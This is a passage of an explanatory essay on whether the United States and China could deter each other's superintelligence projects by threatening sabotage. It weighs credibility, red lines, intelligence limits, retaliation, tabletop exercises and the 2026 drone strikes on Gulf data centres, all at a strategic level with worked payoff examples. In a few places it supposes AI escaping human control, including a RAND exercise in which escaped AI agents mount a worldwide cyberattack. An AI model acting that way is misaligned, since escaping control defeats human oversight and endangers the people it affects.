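| Missile strikes on data centres | Very high, because they could start a war | High, though hidden or scattered sites may survive | None |
| Attacks beyond the AI industry | Potentially ruinous | Potentially enormous | None |

A rival would be most willing to take the steps that would hurt an AI project least. Delaney counts sabotage as a success if it delays American AI by at least six months, and thinks China would be far less likely to use severe methods than mild ones.

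Deniability makes sabotage less risky to carry out, because a target that doesn't know who attacked it can't easily hit back. But deniable sabotage, such as Stuxnet, is also a poor way to send a message, because an AI company that blames its own engineers for a failed experiment will run it again.

### Why a state would carry out the threat

Retaliating after a nuclear attack can't undo the destruction, so the backward reasoning described earlier casts doubt on the threat to retaliate. Sabotaging a rival's AI project, by contrast, may prevent the harm a state fears, so the state has a selfish reason to carry out the threat when the time comes. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

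The net execution cost can therefore be negative. Suppose a state would lose 300 if its rival achieved AI dominance, and has three ways to sabotage the rival's project. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much better or worse off each option would leave the state, on average, than doing nothing.

| Method | Cost | Chance of stopping the project | Result if dominance is 10% likely | Result if dominance is 90% likely |
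|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5 | 20% | +1 | +49 |
| Open cyberattack | 20 | 40% | −8 | +88 |
| Missile strikes | 150 | 80% | −126 | +66 |

If the state sees only a 10% chance that the project will lead to dominance, covert sabotage is barely worthwhile, and no other action is. If it sees a 90% chance, even missile strikes that could start a war are better than doing nothing. So the credibility of the threat depends heavily on how seriously the state takes superintelligence.

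A formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people) suggests why a state can't wait and threaten revenge instead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares the race with a nuclear standoff. Let f be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the harm from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the upfront cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

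(I + (1 − f)D)/f.

If f is 10%, D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100, so the fear of retaliation protects both sides. Nothing similar protects the loser of an AGI race in this model, because the winner dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. If that is right, a state that wants to stop its rival has to act before the rival succeeds.

Governments might not carry out such a threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take a similar risk to stop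 a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that most people regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. That makes an attack more politically damaging for the state that carries it out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once governments understand what is at stake, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject three RAND researchers' complaint that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They regard the bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Opinion could well shift as they expect, but a state that attacked before then would suffer the full political damage.

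The most severe step short of nuclear war may also be impractical. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, the 80% in the table is too high for conventional missiles, and the threat would have to rely on cyberattacks and covert sabotage, or on destroying a few especially important sites.

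### Why the rival might try anyway

A state can be certain that sabotage is coming and still think the project is worth attempting. Suppose success would be worth 100 and trying costs 10. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, then on average the state gets

100(1 − s) − 10,

which is above zero unless s is greater than 0.9. None of the three methods in the table is that reliable. Even with missile strikes that work 80% of the time, the state would come out 10 ahead on average, provided it lost nothing but the project. The chance s also has to allow for the possibility that the rival doesn't attack at all. If the rival is 95% likely to attack and the attack is 80% likely to work, s is only 0.76.

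A larger prize makes the state harder to deter. If success is worth 1,000, the state should try unless sabotage is more than 99% likely to stop it. This is a problem for MAIM because the belief that superintelligence brings dominance makes one state willing to carry out sabotage and the other willing to risk it. It is therefore easier to make a sabotage threat credible than potent, which is the reverse of the problem with nuclear threats.

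In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related objection. A state that gives in to the threat has to stop its AI programme, and one that defies it risks having a rival stop the programme. The second outcome is essentially as bad for the state as the first, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

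Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. In the example, if protection raises the cost of trying from 10 to 40, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the state falls from 90% to 60%.

They also suggest aiming threats at especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that states choose safer ones. This is their best reply to the RAND objection, because a state that gives up one method keeps the rest of its programme. Suppose that a slower programme run by human researchers would be worth 60 and nobody would attack it, while a recursion would be worth 100. If both cost the same, they are equally attractive when the chance of sabotage is 40%, because 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60, and any higher chance should deter a state from attempting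 the recursion.

This works only if the slower programme is safe from attack and remains attractive. A state that expects its rival to start a recursion in secret may think the slower programme will be worthless.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state ignores the warnings and fortifies its project, other states learn that it is bent on dominance, which lets them justify stronger action. That information might be valuable, but by then deterrence has failed and the remaining options are more dangerous.

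### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

MIRI lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatener can monitor the red line.
3. The threatener can communicate it clearly.
4. The target believes that the threatener is able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes that the threatener is willing to.
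6. The threatened harm outweighs what the target would gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks that MAIM has trouble with nearly all of them. On the fourth and sixth, the main objection is that sabotage delays AI projects without stopping them. Developers watch their models closely during training, so they may notice interference, and they can restore a version saved before it began. It is also hard to attack enough of the hardware. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, and AI chips are spread across many sites with different operators. Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in a tabletop exercise, though there had been few such exercises.

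In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that sabotaging data centres doesn't stop people from inventing better algorithms and chips. As these improve, a project needs fewer machines and can spread them out more, until destroying a big data centre no longer makes much difference. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress but not halt it permanently.

A delay could still matter a great deal, because dominance depends on how far ahead a state is. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If sabotage held up the leading American projects for six months while Chinese work continued, it would wipe out a lead of that size. The United States might then lose its chance to dominate China, even though its projects survived. This weakens MIRI's objection, but only if one side suffers most of the sabotage. If each side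 delays the other by six months, the gap stays the same.

Sabotage can also do harm beyond delaying a project. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work, even if it was as capable as before. Such a threat could be fairly effective without destroying anything if American developers couldn't check the model thoroughly.

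The larger difficulty is repeating the attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether states would eventually run out of usable methods as each side repaired its weaknesses. If a state had four secret ways into a rival's projects, and each delayed the projects by six months before the rival closed it, the total delay would be two years. That might be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want MAIM to hold for some years while governments develop a system of inspections, but it wouldn't support a lasting standoff like the nuclear one.

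MIRI thinks that states would probably have to threaten wider punishment to make up for the weakness of sabotage. In the earlier example, if the attacker also did 50 units of other damage whenever it stopped the project, the break-even chance of sabotage would fall from 90% to 60%. But attacks on targets outside the AI industry would be much more likely to start a war, so the threat would be more severe but less credible. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those activities are easier to see and interrupt, but stopping them would mean giving up or delaying some of AI's benefits.

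### Vague red lines

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at fully automated AI research by a fleet of thousands of AIs. MIRI objects that this line comes very late. By then a rival may have little time to notice the research and respond. A developer could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too.

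This problem has become more practical since MIRI raised it. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only helps people, but AI systems now do a growing share of the engineering. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably already visible. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge when people had stopped contributing anything important.

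Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They think governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks, and that if talks failed, mild sabotage would show where the line was.

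A vague threat can deter, as Schelling's image of a slope with no clear edge suggests. But deterring attacks on a power grid is a rather easy case, because a foreign government loses nothing in peacetime by staying well away from anything that might trigger retaliation. A government that stays well away from advanced AI research may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so it has a strong reason to find out how far it can go.

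### Seeing what the rival is doing

A red line also has to be visible to foreign spies. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes four reasons why it may not be:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, designs and ways of using data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.
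- A breakthrough could happen faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because the same information helps a state to check on its rival and to copy its work.

Poor information can lead a state to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack an innocent project. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

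False alarms could be common even if the intelligence is fairly good. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 suspicious projects are really bids for dominance, and that analysts raise the alarm over 90% of those and 10% of the others. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If every alarm led to sabotage, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit projects that weren't bids for dominance. The threat would still look strong by Myerson's measure, because a project that crossed the line would be 80 percentage points more likely to be sabotaged than one that didn't.

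The fear of missing a real bid could make this worse. A government that thinks missing one would mean permanent defeat will want to act on weaker evidence. Its rival knows this and may attack first. Mazarr recalls that Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the dangers, because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state must be able to tell whether a rival has crossed a red line before it can enforce that line, but under this plan it gains that ability only after its threat has succeeded. The argument isn't entirely circular, since a government could demand inspections at sites it already knew about, and satellites can find large data centres.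 The main difficulty is hidden projects, because inspecting known sites would not settle suspicions about them.

Hendrycks and Khoja are also only partly right that the danger would be the same without MAIM. Rivals might misread each other's AI projects under any policy, but the mistake is more dangerous if both have publicly said that such projects justify an attack.

### Retaliation against the saboteur

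Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on seven counts. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, comes from an identifiable enemy, and leaves the victim able to hit back with weapons that will almost certainly work. MAIM lacks these certainties, since the target might not know who had attacked it and the attack might not work. AI might also escape human control, which nuclear weapons don't do on their own. Governments also don't yet share an understanding of MAIM, as they did of mutual destruction.

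Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need retaliation or attribution. This answers some of the comparisons, because a state can fear losing its project even if it would never learn who destroyed it, just as a good lock deters burglars who don't know who made it.

Wildeford and Delaney say the biggest problem with threats of sabotage is that the target might retaliate, and the saboteur knows this. They read the 2018 American nuclear policy statement as saying that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Suppose sabotage would spare China an expected loss of 100, and war with the United States would mean a loss of 4,000. A 1% risk of war adds an expected loss of 40, so China should still go ahead. A 3% risk adds 120, so China should hold back. A target can therefore undermine a threat of sabotage by making its own threat to retaliate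 more believable.

Attribution does matter here, because China would have less to fear from American retaliation if it expected to stay hidden. The milder and more secret steps are therefore the hardest for the United States to deter. The prospect of retaliation would most discourage China from taking the severe steps, which MAIM may need to be potent.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. It calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. The detailed policy would be largely classified, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. Such a strategy would increase the penalty for sabotage, although sanctions alone would probably not outweigh a rival's fear of permanent subjugation.

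### One estimate of the odds

Delaney divides the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the United States leads and China considers sabotage:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect China |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to cause a delay of at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up anyway |
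| If so, the United States backs down and doesn't risk a world war | About 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing, or that they can protect their projects |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would raise the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten would lower it to 15%. The claims also affect one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

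Because the second claim requires actual sabotage, much of the 25% is the probability that China attacks American AI projects and the United States then gives way. That isn't quite the probability that the *threat* works. If the United States slowed down beforehand because it expected an attack, deterrence would have worked without making the second claim true. Delaney allows for this possibility, but the multiplication doesn't measure it separately. The estimate is best read as one informed person's view that MAIM is a serious possibility but not the default.

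### Making projects harder to sabotage

Several proposals from 2026 would protect AI projects from attack instead of threatening to sabotage them. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. Mazarr recommends that countries hide, disperse and protect their AI infrastructure and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

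Such promises need support, because Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that both countries sabotage each other in a game they play only once. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests reducing the motive for an attack. If the United States could show that it wouldn't use an AI lead against its rivals, they would have less to lose by letting it get ahead. But a state with complete dominance could later change its mind, and nobody could make it keep its word.

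Mazarr argues for resilience because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and to be better at some things than others, so that no government ever faces a sudden and total defeat. In that case, a threat of sabotage would be much less credible, because there would be less to prevent, but states would also need it less.

If a government comes to fear sudden defeat, better security for its rival's AI project could be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, only missiles will be left. In the earlier table, when dominance is 90% likely, the state does best with an open cyberattack, which leaves it 88 better off than doing nothing. If better security cut the success rate of cyberattacks to 10% and of covert sabotage to 5%, those methods would be worth only 7 and 8.5, while missile strikes would still be worth 66.

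## When easier sabotage would be tested or used

Better security would make sabotage harder, but advances in AI could make it easier. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and thought this would make cyber warfare dramatically easier. In the same paper, Fearon was less sure that attackers would benefit, because AI that is good at breaking into networks should also be good at finding intruders.

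If sabotage gets easier, a state running an advanced AI project (the developer) may become more careful about crossing a rival's red line. But the rival (the saboteur) may also stop waiting for a violation, because attacking has become easy enough to be worthwhile even without one.

### Attacks that cost almost nothing

A developer can try to deter sabotage by protecting its project so well that an attack would probably fail. In a chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that this works only if attacking isn't cheap, because a saboteur that loses almost nothing by trying has little reason not to try, even if it will almost certainly fail. Military strategists can usually ignore this problem because nearly everything in conventional warfare is expensive, but some attacks on AI projects would need very little investment.

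Suppose that stopping a project would be worth 100 to the saboteur, and that good security has cut the chance of success to 2%. Each attempt is then worth 2 on average. If an attempt costs 5, the saboteur won't make it. If it costs 0.5, the saboteur will attack, and can keep attacking. Fifty attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success and cost at most 25 in total. In practice, the developer would learn from failed attempts, so later ones would probably be less likely to succeed, but the developer would have to keep learning faster than the saboteur.

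Deterring sabotage by threatening punishment is also difficult, because a saboteur can use hackers, hired agents or missiles and need not risk an army as an invader does. The developer therefore has to threaten something in the saboteur's own country. Damaging the saboteur's AI industry in return may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might be happy for both sides' projects to suffer. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A harsher threat is harder to believe. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably discourage a large missile attack on either country's AI facilities, but nobody would expect a nuclear response to a few corrupted files. Neither government can be certain where between these two cases the threshold for a nuclear response lies.

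Secrecy further weakens the threat of punishment. If the saboteur thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty of 40 amounts to an expected penalty of only 2. But an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to do much damage.

A developer that can neither block nor punish easy attacks might attack first to destroy its rival's means of sabotage. Mueller counts this as a form of protection, although between the United States and China it could start a major war. Easy sabotage could therefore lead to violence even if the rival never carried it out.

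But a state won't attack just because it can do so easily. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering work and then making better use of the results. In that case, wrecking an American laboratory would destroy something China wanted to copy. A secret way into the laboratory's computers would be more valuable for spying than for sabotage, and using it for sabotage might reveal it.

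### Why two states might sabotage each other

Root models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Root finds that the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but that they sabotage each other anyway.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Each state gets 10 if neither commits sabotage. A state that commits sabotage gains an advantage worth 5 but loses 2 by doing so, and its victim loses 8. In each cell of the table, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

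| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| United States sabotages | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 13 by sabotaging and 10 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 2 by holding back. Sabotage leaves it 3 better off either way. China is in the same position, so both states sabotage, and each gets 5 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back.

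If the cost of sabotage rose from 2 to 6, sabotage would leave a state worse off by 1 whatever its rival did, and both would hold back. If the cost fell from 6 to 2, both would sabotage. Two governments that had left each other's projects alone for years could therefore start sabotaging them without either becoming more hostile.

Game theorists often find that players cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later. Suppose each state promises not to sabotage unless the other does, and to sabotage in every round after that. A state that breaks the promise gets a payoff of 13 once and then 5 a round, instead of 10 a round. It does better to keep the promise if the chance of another round is more than 37.5%.

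Root concludes, more pessimistically, that repeating the game strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the rivalry less stable, as does adding pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AI makes possible. One plausible reason is that if the state that gets ahead in a race to AGI can win outright, there may be no later round in which the loser can punish it. In the example, the promise breaks down if the chance of another round falls to 30%. The victim also has to notice the sabotage and know who did it.

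The possibility of pre-emption makes waiting dangerous. A government that would rather leave its rival alone may still attack if it thinks the rival is about to strike and that striking first would weaken the other side's reply.

Root also considers how shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI, AI whose goals don't match its makers', and the spread of dangerous systems, could create the conditions for cooperation. Suppose in the example that sabotage drives projects into secrecy and makes them skip safety tests, adding 4 units of expected harm to each country. The state that commits the sabotage then ends up 1 unit worse off, so it has a reason to stop. But a government might think that sabotage makes everyone safer by slowing a reckless project, in which case shared danger would give it another reason to attack.

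Nobody knows the real payoffs, and two countries with many competing companies and agencies may not behave like two players. Root's result is best read as a warning about what could happen if sabotage is both easy to carry out and useful.

### What players do in exercises

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies in a crisis, give some idea of how decision-makers might see the choice. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, according to Abecassis of MIRI. The sabotage slowed the projects but didn't stop them, and this became a stable pattern.

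The players evidently used sabotage routinely rather than saving it to punish violations, much as cyber persistence theory would predict. They ended up in something like the bottom right-hand corner of the table above. This was fairly stable, but it wasn't deterrence, because neither side gave anything up to avoid being sabotaged.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants advised an American president after hearing that China would spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted the government's help. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and took more seriously options that would help American AI but might make relations with China less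 stable. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

Everyone in the room had the same intelligence reports but disagreed about how much was at stake. That fits Mueller's view that leaders' beliefs about AGI will affect stability more than the true state of the technology.

Exercises like these prove very little. Offering sabotage as an option in a game encourages players to try it, and the RAND participants only recommended policies. Neither exercise compared easy sabotage with hard sabotage, so we can't tell whether players would have attacked less if sabotage had been harder. Researchers could test this with Booth and Reddie's method of watching players change their plans in hundreds of games, if they made sabotage harder for some groups than for others.

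In April 2025, Abecassis asked why governments weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Perhaps some were doing so secretly. Mazarr offers a simpler explanation, at least for China. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching, and that they think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, China has had little motive for sabotage, and its restraint may not last if those experts change their minds.

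### Where to put a data centre

A data centre's location affects how much a rival would risk by attacking it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want data centres to be far from cities so that an attack would spare civilians. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, putting possible targets near civilians, as a way a developer might make its threats to retaliate more believable. The attacker knows that an attack that kills people who live nearby is more likely to provoke a violent response.

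Suppose a rival would gain 100 by destroying a data centre that had crossed a red line, and 30 by destroying one that hadn't, since that would still weaken a competitor. The rival would lose 4,000 in a war. The other losses in the table are munitions and political damage, and all the numbers are made up.

| Site | Chance that a strike leads to war | Other costs | Total expected cost | What the rival does |
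|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a city | 2.5% | 20 | 120 | Never strikes |
| Remote, with a large staff | 1% | 10 | 50 | Strikes only after a violation |
| Remote, with almost no staff | 0.4% | 4 | 20 | Strikes either way |

If the data centre is in a city, the threat of a missile strike is a bluff, and the developer can test the red line without much fear. If it is in a remote place with a large staff, both the threat and the promise to leave a compliant project alone are believable. But if hardly anyone works there, a strike might seem little worse than vandalism, and the rival could be tempted to carry one out even if the developer hasn't crossed the red line.

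So moving data centres away from people strengthens the threat of sabotage but can weaken the assurance that goes with it. The two recommendations conflict because they serve different purposes. Hendrycks and his co-authors want a rival to be able to stop a dangerous project without starting a catastrophe, while Mueller is considering how a developer could avoid being attacked.

Putting a data centre in a city to protect it could go badly wrong if the rival became more frightened. If the rival came to think that destroying the project was worth 200, it would strike despite the expected loss of 120. Many people could die, and the chance of war would be two and a half times as high as at the remote site with a large staff. A government also couldn't easily defend shielding computers with its own citizens.

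Remote sites therefore seem the better choice, provided that something else, such as a believable promise to retaliate, deters an unprovoked strike. But if a rival's easiest method is to corrupt the software, moving the data centres makes that no harder. And if only one country moved its data centres, it alone would become easier to attack.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes caused structural damage and cut off power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that they knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates cloud region, and that Iran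 confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

Iran doesn't seem to have attacked Gulf data centres to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain, in which Iran also attacked its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) emphasises that the data centres served the American military as well as ordinary customers, and that Washington had treated investment in them as a test of loyalty. Iran may have had both motives,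 and under either one it attacked the data centres because they were useful to its enemies, whether or not they ran AI.

In the terms used earlier, this attack counts as use. Iran wasn't punishing the Emirates or Bahrain for crossing a red line about AI, and they couldn't have avoided the strikes by slowing their research. The attack must have made Iran's threats against other data centres more believable. But if Iran wanted to do economic damage or hurt the American military, a Gulf government might have had to give up much of its relationship with the United States to be safe, and a threat like that offers very little assurance.

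The attack also shows how quickly the risk of carrying out a threat can change. In peacetime, a drone strike on an American company's property could have started a war. Once the war had begun, hitting one more target added little to the danger Iran already faced. Mueller had noted that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to apply pressure or to weaken its economy and armed forces. In such a war, an attack that both governments had treated as a last resort could become an ordinary military option.

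Sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Delaney used a six-month delay as a measure of successful sabotage. But a long outage at a few sites doesn't necessarily mean a long delay to an AI project, because a cloud company can move its customers to other regions and may have commercial or safety reasons not to reopen the sites quickly. The strikes have at least cast doubt on the Gulf states' multibillion-dollar plans for AI, so an attack may slow AI development even if that isn't the attacker's aim.

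Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also reports attacks on data centres outside the Gulf, in Russia and Ukraine. Those countries were already at war too, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a government would strike first in peacetime to stop a rival's AI project. They may still make such a strike more likely. Most people may regard bombing a data centre as outrageous, as Wildeford and Delaney argued, but each new attack probably makes it seem a bit less so.

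### Remedies and what they give up

*Resilience* means building an AI industry that can keep working after an attack. Most resilience measures don't threaten anyone, which is a great advantage over new weapons. But the developer pays for them in advance, even if no attack comes, and a saboteur can look for any remaining weak point. Mueller expects private companies to resist these measures unless they are convinced that the protection is worth the loss of efficiency.

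Frelinger and Mueller's proposed AGI Rideout strategy calls for protecting data centres and for the United States to be able to counter new weapons that a rival develops with AI. It draws on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and aims to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead. A country that could survive losing the race would have less reason to sabotage the winner.

In the earlier table of sabotage methods, a state would lose 300 if its rival achieved dominance. When dominance was 90% likely, missile strikes left the state 66 better off than doing nothing. If the state could cut its loss to 150, missile strikes would leave it 42 worse off than doing nothing, but covert sabotage would still leave it 22 better off and an open cyberattack 34. Lowering the stakes therefore removes the incentive for the most dangerous attacks first, while covert sabotage and cyberattacks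 remain worthwhile until the stakes fall much further.

Governments could also lower the stakes by making more modest claims about what AI will do. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an anxious rival, though companies looking for investors have good reason to oversell it. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the other side could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and new ways of delivering its weapons. If leaders shared that view, they would have much less reason to fear a rival developing AGI first.

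Mazarr's alternative to threats of sabotage is *mutual restraint*. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that promises alone won't be enough when the two countries trust each other so little. Each would also keep several ways to retaliate, so that neither could expect to get away with an attack.

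A promise is more believable if breaking it means losing something. Suppose the two states in the prisoner's dilemma also exchanged technology worth 4 to each of them, and either would end the exchange if it discovered sabotage. A state that was certain to be caught would lose a total of 6 to gain an advantage worth 5, so it would hold back as long as its rival did. If it had only an even chance of being caught, its expected loss would be 4, and sabotage would be worthwhile again. But sharing technology can also make a rival better at sabotage.

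*Better attribution* would help with this, because it makes secret attacks riskier without making data centres any harder to build. Mueller considers it desirable without qualification. It could also prevent a government from blaming its rival for an accident. In another exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, which simulated a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control, finding out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. But a government may have to reveal how its spies work to convince others who was responsible. Supporters of MAIM also have reason for mixed feelings, because the mild, deniable steps at the bottom of the escalation ladder become riskier if a rival can trace every attack.

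*Inspection* could tie sabotage to a visible violation, so developers who followed the rules would have less to fear. In the earlier example, analysts raised false alarms over 10% of innocent projects, and about two-thirds of the attacks hit the wrong target. If inspectors cut the false alarm rate to 1%, that share would fall to about one in six. Developers could then expect compliance to lower their risk of attack substantially, and a saboteur would find it harder to pass off an unprovoked attack as enforcement.

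Inspections could reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe compare AI with nuclear energy, where inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's army. Military and civilian AI are so closely connected that a thorough inspection could expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses, and show a potential saboteur where to strike. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect governments to refuse such inspections, and suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI easy to recognise. These standards might help with AI in weapons, but they wouldn't reveal a civilian laboratory that had begun an intelligence recursion.

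Inspectors could only count chips and measure electricity use, which fits MIRI's preference for red lines that are easier to see. A developer would then reveal far fewer secrets. But two data centres with the same chips and electricity use could be doing different work, so an inspector might still be unable to tell which had broken the rules.
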